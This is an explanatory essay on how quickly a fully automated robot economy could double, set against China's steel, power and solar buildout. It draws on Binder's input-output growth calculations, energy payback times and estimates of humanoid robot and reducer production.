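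Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that the International Energy Agency's (IEA) forecasts rose considerably after it changed its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland examined every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and write in pv magazine that the agency was mostly right about total energy demand but greatly underestimated solar. Even its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had yearly solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, a level the world had already reached in 2025 by some counts.

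Forecasters who extended past percentage growth did better, at least for a while. Breyer (2011) used growth rates and falling costs to forecast 600 to 1,600 GW of solar by 2020, and the actual figure was about 750 GW.

Over longer periods the same approach overshoots. Solar grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, doubling about every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) showed that at this rate solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 it supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the world's energy. Solar capacity has doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2012.

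Jakhmola and colleagues tested several methods by giving them data only up to 2015 and comparing their forecasts for 2023 with what happened.

| Method | Solar's share of world electricity, 2023 | Wind's share, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 12% | 13% |
| Logistic curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| Their own model | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Actual | 5.3% | 7% |

The logistic curve did badly because data from early in a boom contain almost no information about its ceiling, K. Well before the year of fastest growth, t₀, the formula reduces to y ≈ K × e^(b(t − t₀)). Doubling K and making t₀ one doubling time later gives almost the same early curve, so a forecaster who sees only the early years cannot tell the two apart.

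Extrapolating past growth would also have overestimated Chinese steel output. If output had kept growing at its 2000 to 2007 rate, it would have reached almost 2,300 million tonnes in 2015, nearly three times what China actually made.

Jakhmola and colleagues trained their model on 13,000 simulated worlds, each with 150 countries that adopt a technology at different times and expand its use in one or two bursts. The model's good score somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the team compared several versions and kept the best one for each technology. Its forecasts also become very uncertain over long periods. For 2050, the middle 90% of its results for solar's share of electricity range from 10% to 47%.

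A model based on past trends cannot predict sudden breaks, such as those caused by geopolitical upheaval. Past growth is a good guide only while its causes stay roughly the same, and replacing human workers with robots would remove one of the causes that shaped every growth rate in the data.

### Is China's record too fast or too slow a guide?

Analysts chose China's buildout as a benchmark because it was extremely fast, so it would be too fast a forecast for a typical industrialising country such as India.

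The past record is probably slower than the true limit, because a small group of countries rarely includes the fastest possible one. Suppose five countries have industrialised, and a sixth is equally likely to rank anywhere among them in speed. It has a one in six chance of being the fastest. If ten more countries industrialise instead, the chance that at least one beats the old record is 10 in 15, or two-thirds. These odds assume that the newcomers resemble the earlier countries, so they are a poor guide to an economy with very different technology.

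China's growth was also catch-up growth, so its record overstates how fast industries can grow when they must invent their techniques along the way. This matters much less when builders can copy existing plants, as anyone expanding conventional steelmaking could. The advantage of copying may also be smaller than it seems, since Japan's earlier steel boom was faster than China's and Cherp's team found no higher peak growth rates among latecomers.

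China's record is too fast a guide for a country that cannot sell abroad, or for the world as a whole, because exports sped up its growth. It exported about 110 million tonnes of steel in 2015. If its mills had made that much less, their output would have doubled every 6.1 years instead of every 5.6. Exports sped up solar manufacturing far more, because it relied on foreign buyers during its fastest years. China's steelmakers also relied on foreign ore. The world has no outside buyers or suppliers, and its steel output would take about 16 years to double at its 2000 to 2015 growth rate.

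Weak demand makes the record understate how fast China could have built, as the overcapacity in steel after 2011 showed. Output also understates capacity in newer industries. SaurEnergy's *1,700 GW of Renewable Projects Stalled Worldwide Due to Grid Constraints* reports IEA figures showing that in 2024 the world's factories could have made nearly twice as many solar modules and about three times as many battery cells as they did.

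de l'Epine (2026), who works on the IEA's solar programme, argues that the world cannot install 1,000 GW a year until markets in Africa and Latin America grow. Lopez and colleagues expect installations to reach that level by 2030. For 2026, even the high scenario in TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* is only 724 GW. The manufacturers already have enough factories for 1,000 GW, so the dispute is entirely about buyers and electricity grids.

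A lack of buyers probably distorted steel's growth record more than exports did. Removing exports lengthens the doubling time by about half a year. From 2000 to 2007, when Chinese mills could still sell nearly everything they made, the doubling time was two years shorter than over the whole period, though partly because output started from a smaller base.

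## How quickly could a running robot economy double?

If a robot economy already has the right mix of mines, steelworks and machine factories, its doubling time depends on how long its equipment takes to make an equal amount of new equipment. Most researchers who have estimated this put it at about a year. By comparison, Chinese steel output took 3.6 years to double even in its fastest seven years of growth.

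### Two quick estimates

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's machines and plentiful AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

The first estimate compares what factories make in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value (sales minus purchased materials and services) using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers would need about two years (5.4 / 2.6) to match the existing stock.

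The note gives both figures in billions, but they must be in trillions. The United States has about 13 million manufacturing workers, so $2.6 billion would be only $200 of output per worker per year. According to Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produced the figures, also counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings nationwide.

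Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens it slightly. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would also cost something. They expect running factories day and night to outweigh this. They also suggest that AI management could make factories more productive and cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that the first doublings would take roughly a year or less.

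Dividing the stock by yearly additions gives a doubling time of about two years, which is too long because it ignores compounding. If each new machine starts work at once, the stock grows at a rate of 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. If 8% of the equipment also wears out each year, growth falls to 0.40 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

The adjustment for AI management has the weakest support. In later work, Binder used government data showing that a factory in the top tenth of its industry produces about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs. He assumed that AI could close only a third of that gap, which is far less than a two- to fourfold gain. The estimate also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. By Binder's figures, electricity needs about $7.60 of plant for each dollar of yearly sales, compared with less than $1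 for manufacturing.

The second estimate is the time a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

They lengthen the five-month doubling time for two reasons. First, manufacturers now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If robots doubled every year, a new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, so the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. With a two-year doubling time it would rise only fivefold, and each robot would have done almost five times as much work as in five months, which would roughly offset the increase. Second, building faster costs more. Factories now take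 one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building them within weeks.

These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. The authors then halve it, assuming that human office work accounts for half the cost of a robot and that AI could do this work almost for free. The result is again about a year or less, but they trust this method less than the first. It depends heavily on today's wages. If competition among robots cut the price of their work to a quarter, the simple payback time would rise from five months to 20.

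### The von Neumann growth rate

Neither estimate follows the whole supply chain from mine to finished machine. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to do this in a paper published in English in 1945. His method gives the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, with free robot labour, and has 200 machines. A steel plant needs two machines per tonne of annual output. A machine plant needs one machine for each new machine it makes per year, and each new machine takes half a tonne of steel.

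| | Machines installed | Output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel plants | 100 | 50 tonnes |
| Machine plants | 100 | 100 machines |

The machine plants use all 50 tonnes of steel to make 100 new machines a year. The economy started with 200, so it grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, 20 of the 100 new ones are replacements, so growth falls to 0.4 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

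The result depends on dividing the machines equally. With 150 machines in steel plants and 50 in machine plants, the economy could make steel for 150 new machines but build only 50. It would grow half as fast until it had moved enough machines to the machine plants. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this point to the United States, which has too little machinery, metal and construction capacity for the fastest growth, so the first doublings would be slower than the steady rate.

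A real economy has hundreds of industries, but the condition for steady growth is the same:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A gives the materials each industry uses up per unit of output, B gives the equipment and buildings it needs, and D gives the yearly replacement of what wears out. Everything the economy makes therefore goes into current production, replacement or expansion. Only one growth rate g satisfies the equation with positive output in every industry. In the example with wear, machine output m must equal (g + 0.1) × 2m, so g is 0.4.

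### Binder's calculation for American industry

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the American economy. He divided it into 398 industries using the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. He added official figures for each industry's equipment and buildings and the wear on them, plus about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations that private firms rely on. He left out household consumption and foreign trade.

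The growth rate depends on how many hours the equipment runs, so Binder compared four cases. In the first, plants run as they do now. In the second, they reach full capacity within their present shifts. In the third, the "emergency" case, they run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. In the fourth, a theoretical limit, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. The table shows yearly growth rates as he adds each cost in turn.

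| Costs included | Present hours | Full capacity | Emergency | 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| More costly mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to run somewhere between the last two columns. Before consumption, that gives growth of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling time of nine to 14 months. Steelworks and power stations already run all night, so they would gain little from longer hours. Building sites would gain much more, since construction runs 40 hours a week in Binder's data.

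Robots add little cost. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body that does the work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 share of a data centre that runs the AI for about 130. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double, because most of the capital it has to copy is buildings and machinery. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lower the annual growth rate in the emergency case from 0.79 to 0.46, which would lengthen the doubling time to a year and a half.

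In the fastest-growing economy, construction would account for 19.5% of output instead of today's 4.7%, machinery for 17.1% instead of 1.1%, and primary metals, the group that includes steel, for 6.7% instead of 0.6%. Heavy industry would therefore matter even more than it did in China's buildout.

Binder assumed that mines and wells would need twice as much capital, to allow for poorer deposits and the cost of replacing fossil fuels. Depletion of metals alone would be a much smaller problem. He estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, mining a tonne of iron would take only 1.4 times as much capital as it does now, because rich and poor iron ores differ little. A tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much. Oil is scarcer. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain.

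Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Binder's figures support this for oil but not for iron. China's boom raises a different worry, because ore prices soared while miners were still opening new pits. Miners could plan ahead in a steadily growing economy, but Binder's method assumes they do.

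Building delays slow growth because materials sit in unfinished plants without producing anything. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, the average wait is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a plant that takes a year to build. Recorded Chinese projects took 1.0 to 1.6 years for steel and 2.1 to 2.5 years for thermal power. Doubling the average wait for buildings to a year, which matches a two-year project, would reduce growth in the emergency case from 0.66 to 0.59 before the extra mining costs. Building at China's actual speed would therefore be only a modest obstacle at these growth rates.

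Results for other rich countries are similar. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at present hours for 18 of them, using coarser tables that cover only 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considered unreliable, growth rates averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The 18 did not include China, but Binder expects Chinese industry to grow somewhat faster because it uses more labour and less machinery for a given output.

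### Consumption and electric power

A country is unlikely to reinvest all its output, so the last row of the table uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against greater output later. Growth falls to between 0.32 and 0.57 a year, and the doubling time rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a simpler case in which an economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months, as do the goods and services it provides to people.

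Replacing fossil fuels slows growth by about as much. The table below shows the emergency case, including robot and computing costs but not building delays or consumption. Each row assumes that one source supplies the entire grid, at the equipment costs that American government researchers project.

| Power source | Growth at 2023 costs | Growth at 2030 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
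| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

The same calculation with today's fuel mix gives 0.79, or 11 months. Four hours of batteries would not last through the night, so doubling on a dependable all-solar grid would be slower than the table suggests, unless factories stopped after dark.

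Power becomes the slowest sector because solar panels need so much capital per unit of electricity. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* notes that a panel takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it. An economy that ran only on such panels, and used as much electricity per unit of output as before, could grow by at most 100% a year.

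With the same building delays as before, solar with four-hour batteries would give growth of very roughly 0.40 a year. If people also consumed almost half of the output, the economy would take a little over three years to double. Chinese steel output doubled at close to that pace from 2000 to 2007, but here the whole economy would be doubling.

### Using different production methods

All of these figures assume American production methods from 2017, which firms designed around expensive human workers. Binder later estimated how fast the economy could grow with other methods that firms use or have used. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

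He is most confident about removing things that only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. In the emergency case, with robot costs and shorter building delays, removing them raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88. He also considers better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and methods that use more labour and less machinery. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because the economy will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out. The four changes together raise growth to between 1.3 and 1.4.

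Binder then allowed each industry to choose from older production methods, using American tables back to 1947. Firms have since replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but increased the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the American von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Free robot labour would make some of the old methods attractive again. Combining them with three of his other changes gives growth of 1.7 to 1.8 a year, a doubling time of about five months.

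These higher rates are less certain. Most of the older products differ from modern ones, so Binder can compare only 97 of the 398 industries across the decades. Building delays also matter more as growth speeds up. If nothing wears out, the delay formula used earlier for China becomes g = r × e^(−gL), where g is growth, r is growth without delays and L is the average wait in years. With a six-month wait, doubling the productivity of capital raises r from 1 to 2 but raises growth from 0.70 to 1.13, an increase of about 60%.

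### Why these rates are higher than China's

The identity g = s/v − d, which linked China's investment rate to its growth, helps explain the difference. The table starts from China's 2001 to 2007 values and assumes 5% annual wear throughout.

| Case | Investment rate s | Capital-output ratio v | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2001 to 2007 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| Same equipment, everything reinvested | 1.00 | 2.4 | 0.37 |
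| Ratio that matches Binder's 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 0.59 |
| Same ratio, China's peak investment rate | 0.44 | 1.6 | 0.23 |

Reinvesting all output accounts for a little over half of the increase from 0.11 to 0.59. The rest comes from a lower capital-output ratio, because a robot economy would run its equipment longer hours and not need to build flats and shops for its workforce. If a robot economy invested only 44% of its output, as China did from 2012 to 2015, it would take about three years to double.

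China could not have matched the second row, because its people had to consume part of what it produced and its factories needed workers. Adding factories faster than workers leaves machines idle and raises v. Binder gives the same reason for today's low investment in rich countries, which consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would remove the limit on workers, since the economy could build them along with factories.

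### How much the estimates can prove

Economists were debating very fast growth before these calculations appeared. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments and defined explosive growth as world output more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. They thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, calls the main growth-theory argument "strong but not unfaltering evidence". Epoch AI's later *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that explosive growth may occur in a wider range of scenarios than its researchers had expected.

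Binder's results assume full automation. A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair description, because the method gives a maximum speed under stated assumptions. The remaining objections are about whether those assumptions would hold.

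### Prices and methods that stay the same

Binder's tables measure steel, machines and buildings in dollars, and robots would change most prices. Price changes alone would not alter the growth rate as long as every plant uses the same physical quantities, because a change in the price of steel works like a change of unit. In the two-industry example, counting steel in kilograms instead of tonnes changes half a tonne per machine to 500 kilograms and two machines per tonne to 0.002 machines per kilogram, but growth is still 0.5 a year.

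Grouping different goods together does cause errors. When Binder used 45 industries instead of 398, the American rate fell from 0.61 to 0.54.

GDP depends much more on prices, because it adds up goods at their prices. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell says that real GDP "is not a quantity", and that new goods can change how wealth relates to what people want. Binder therefore forecasts physical output without converting it into GDP. If machines became very cheap, as Chinese solar modules did, a doubling of machinery in a year might appear as much slower growth in official statistics.

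Keeping methods fixed probably makes the estimate too low, since firms would change methods only when doing so helped them. However, no entire economy has ever run on Binder's mix of industries, so nobody has observed the problems that might appear.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Some economists expect a few stubborn tasks to hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. In their model every task is essential, and extra output of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. A simple version with two tasks shows the effect:

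output = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

If a and b are both 2, output is 1. If machines raise a to 200, output rises only to 1.98, because b is still 2.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes grow without limit, but not until around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the simulations depend on an unusual measurement, since they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated each year.

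One reply, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist ten years ago would have been familiar with its components. Epoch AI warns that adding more bottlenecks to a model can amount to forcing the result the modeler wants.

Binder replies that workers whose tasks are automated can move to the tasks that remain. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. His argument depends heavily on this, because at one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes only a little over four years. He also notes that an industrial economy does not need robots to replace babysitters or lawyers.

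The two sides mostly disagree about when full automation will arrive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do the last tasks, the point at which Binder's calculation starts. Trammell and Korinek also find, in their survey of the economic theory, that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research.

### Computer chips

Chip factories are among the most complex plants in the world, and some commentators doubt that the industry could double its most advanced output every year. Binder (posting as djbinder) replied on a public forum that chips make up too small a share of the physical capital to limit a steadily growing economy. Firms could make up for long building times by starting more factories earlier.

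The arithmetic supports him if AI needs about as much computing as he assumes. At growth of 0.6 a year, a plant whose materials wait two years on average ties up e^(0.6 × 2), or 3.3 times, as much capital as one that opens immediately. Binder's fastest-growing economy could supply that extra capital for data centres, because they make up only 0.5% of its output.

The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is much less certain. Binder assumes that imitating one human brain takes a quadrillion calculations a second, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At his central figure, the equipment costs about $3,300 per worker. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing, the equipment would cost $3.3 million per worker, and many human workers would be cheaper. Binder accepts that this would greatly slow growth, but he expects the cost to fall quickly.

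### Who would buy the output

Weak demand ended the growth of Chinese steel, so the objection that demand could limit a robot economy's growth has strong historical support. In a von Neumann economy, factories buy one another's products and need no household customers, but their owners must still want more factories.

Binder gives two reasons to expect reinvestment. Bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Rivalry between firms and countries would also reward those who reinvest. In his example, two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

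Despite these reasons to expect high investment, investors may hold back for a long time. In Epoch AI's economic model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 50 times the size of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. Investors may have been far too cautious, or the model may be wrong. Either way, people did not invest as the model's planner would have, and Binder's estimates with partial reinvestment use a similar planner. A robot economy that reinvested much less than half its output would double more slowly than in any row of his table.

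### Regulation

Governments could slow or forbid construction, but ordinary delays would have a limited effect. In Binder's emergency case, with extra mining costs left out, raising the average wait for buildings from six months to two years lowers growth from 0.66 to 0.48 a year and lengthens the doubling time by about five months, to 1.4 years. A two-year average wait corresponds to about four years of construction, which is how long the Turk coal plant in Arkansas took. The summary of Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* likewise describes roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

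A ban would matter far more. Binder argues that bans would not last, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer and stronger than its neighbours. If its economy doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. China's steel boom partly supports this, because provinces that wanted jobs and tax revenue helped mills evade Beijing's limits. But those provinces only had to evade a government that also wanted growth. If the largest economies agreed on a ban and controlled the supply of advanced chips, a smaller country would find it much harder to start a robot economy.

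## Which of China's doubling times could a robot economy beat?

An economy that doubled every year would beat China's long-run growth rates in steel, cement and power, but that pace applies to an economy already rebuilt for growth, and none exists. The first doubling is a fairer comparison because it starts from today's mix of industries. It also takes longer than later doublings.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

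Binder modelled this transition for the United States, using the 2017 input-output tables grouped into 71 industries. In the model, a planner controls the whole economy and decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. The planner can build new plants only with the output left after supplying existing factories, replacing worn-out equipment, and feeding and housing people.

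The model assumes that robots can already do all the work, and that production methods, the goods and services Americans consume today, and the balance of trade stay fixed. Whether the planner wants the most electricity or the most shoes in ten years, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the final goal near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip does best to join the motorway early.

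A simpler calculation shows why the first doubling is slow. Suppose investors put a share f of today's output, Y, into a separate robot sector every year. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. After t years its capital is

K = (f × Y / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the robot sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when K = vY, where v is the capital-output ratio. Solving for t gives

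t = ln(1 + gv / f) / g

Americans now invest about 13% of national output in new buildings and equipment, including housing. With f = 0.13, g = 0.6 and v = 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, although the robot sector doubles every 1.2 years. Cutting f to 0.001 lengthens the first doubling only to 12.5 years, because even a tiny robot sector soon grows large. So the growth rate g matters much more than the amount invested.

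In the full model, which treats each industry separately, machinery and metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities are slowest. Utilities are mainly electricity, with some gas and water supply. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's physical size because every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years each successive doubling of utilities takes, ignoring building delays.

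| Case | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, present hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Robots and computing at cost, running day and night | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Machinery and metals grow quickly because the United States makes so little of them. Together they make up under 2% of American output, and the fastest-growing economy would need about 24%, so the planner can direct much of the economy's surplus to these two small industries. Electricity grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs far more plant than manufacturing does for each extra dollar of yearly sales.

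Demolishing shops and offices for their materials would speed up the first doubling by a few months at most. Most of the surplus stock is housing, which people still need and which is of little use for building factories.

### Building delays and saving

Binder then added a delay between paying for a plant and using it, and limited how much of its output the economy could reinvest. A half-year delay roughly matches plants that take a year to build. The table shows how many years utilities take to double if plants run day and night.

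| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling, 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| First doubling, 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| First doubling, 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Second doubling, 70% or more | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Second doubling, 50% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Second doubling, 30% | 2.8 | 3.2 | over 3.3 |

Reinvesting more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years, and he expects the second to take about two years.

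Growth could be slower than the model predicts, because the model assumes that robots are ready and investors act immediately. Real investors would hesitate, and early robot crews would make mistakes. It could also be faster, because the model starts from today's economy. If AI gradually takes over more work before it can do everything, firms will probably have built up machinery and power stations by the time full automation arrives.

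### Why energy is the tightest sector

Binder uses each industry's payback time to measure how tightly it limits growth. The payback time is how long an industry's plant must run to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including the amount its suppliers use up. The continuously compounded growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time in years. An industry with a payback time of one year therefore needs at least eight months to double, and so does an economy that depends on it.

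| Industry | Payback time, today's fuels | Payback time, all-electric with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

These figures assume that plants run day and night and that firms have stopped building offices and other things only human workers need. With today's fuels, the whole economy could then double in about seven months. Energy's payback times are only slightly longer than those of other industries, and free energy would raise the growth rate from 1.15 to 1.5 a year. With solar power, one industry nearly determines the whole economy's growth rate, and the doubling time rises to 17 months.

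Much of the solar delay comes from building panels to last for decades. Binder sketches a system of thin panels and storage designed to last one year, which could generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Even counting the factories and delays, energy would allow the economy to double every few weeks. But the design relies on solar cells that no firm has yet made at scale and on decades' worth of engineering progress, so it would do little to speed up a first doubling that began soon.

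### How fast robots could multiply

Binder's planner can order as many robots as the economy can pay for. Denain and Rivière instead examined the factories and parts that robot makers have now. They assumed that human engineers and workers would run the expansion, so robots would not help build robots. The table gives their estimates of 2025 output.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
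|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Robotic arms do most of robots' industrial work today, and their production doubles more slowly than China's steel production did, even over the full 15 years from 2000 to 2015. Humanoid production doubles fastest, but from a tiny base, and buyers mostly want humanoids for research and marketing.

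Making more robots requires more factories. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese firm could build a robot factory in six to nine months if money were unlimited, though ten to twelve is usual. Elsewhere it typically takes two years or more. Western firms could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to re-equip its Louisville plant to make electric vehicles. To make 10 million humanoids a year, firms would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build those factories, a tiny share of the workforce in either China or the United States.

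Parts are a tighter limit, particularly precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. The humanoid in the study's parts list needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, two designs that suit heavily loaded joints. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. If no other product used any, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

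Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, and suppliers already plan to expand. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any surge in demand. They suppose that at the end of 2027 robots become good enough to do most manual work. Under that assumption, they think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. They also applied wartime growth multipliers to the roughly 200,000 humanoids a year they projected for the end of 2027, and got 10 to 30 million. Limits on factories and parts lower that estimate.

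Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) reached a much larger number by comparing the mass of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1.5 tonnes each, or 135 million tonnes. If half of that capacity switched to 80-kilogram robots, it would make roughly a billion a year, and Todd thought the switch might take under five years. Without car factories, annual output that started at 10,000 robots and doubled every year would take 17 years to reach a billion, though he expected advanced AI to shorten this.

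The weight of the cars a factory makes is a poor guide to how many robots it could make instead. A billion humanoids built to Denain and Rivière's parts list would need 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times current output. Todd warned that a particular part might become the bottleneck, and a reader with a manufacturing background replied that robots need precise assembly and calibration that car plants do not do. The reader's estimate of 20 years from laboratory to mass production seems too pessimistic now that Chinese firms ship humanoids by the tens of thousands, but the objection to counting kilograms is sound.

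### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000. According to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, but the body did not disclose its method. Full-year forecasts range from Counterpoint's 50,000 worldwide to more than 100,000 for China alone in TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026).

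The lower counts are more credible, because the two research firms roughly agree and publish figures for individual companies. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. If the full-year total is 50,000 to 55,000, shipments will have doubled about every seven months since 2025, slightly more slowly than the trend Denain and Rivière measured.

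Few of these robots work in factories. Counterpoint Research found that 13% of first-half shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total, while over 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Commercial forecasters do not expect a surge soon. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, a third of the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after a jump in demand.

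Building even a very large number of robots would hardly affect heavy industry directly. Ten million humanoids would weigh 0.8 million tonnes, less than 0.1% of China's current steel output. Robot output could therefore double faster than any industry's has before while steel, cement and power grew no faster than they used to. Robots would affect those industries mainly through the work they could do.

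### The limits that robots would remove

China's boom needed a huge supply of new workers, most of whom came from farms, while a robot economy could manufacture its workers. Working around the clock would mainly help construction, since steelworks and power stations already run through the night.

Robots would remove the limits on saving and demand only partly, because the owners would still have to choose new factories over consumption.

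Four other limits would remain, at least through the first doubling. One is ore supply, because new mines need railways and ports. Australian iron ore output took almost eight years to double during China's boom, even with very high prices.

Another is the wait for specialised equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* separates the time it takes to make a machine from the time a customer waits for it. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years because so many other orders are ahead of theirs. Binder leaves the queue out of his growth rates, which is reasonable for an economy that has had time to build more transformer factories. But buyers would still face the queue during the first doubling, and it would probably lengthen as every investor ordered at once.

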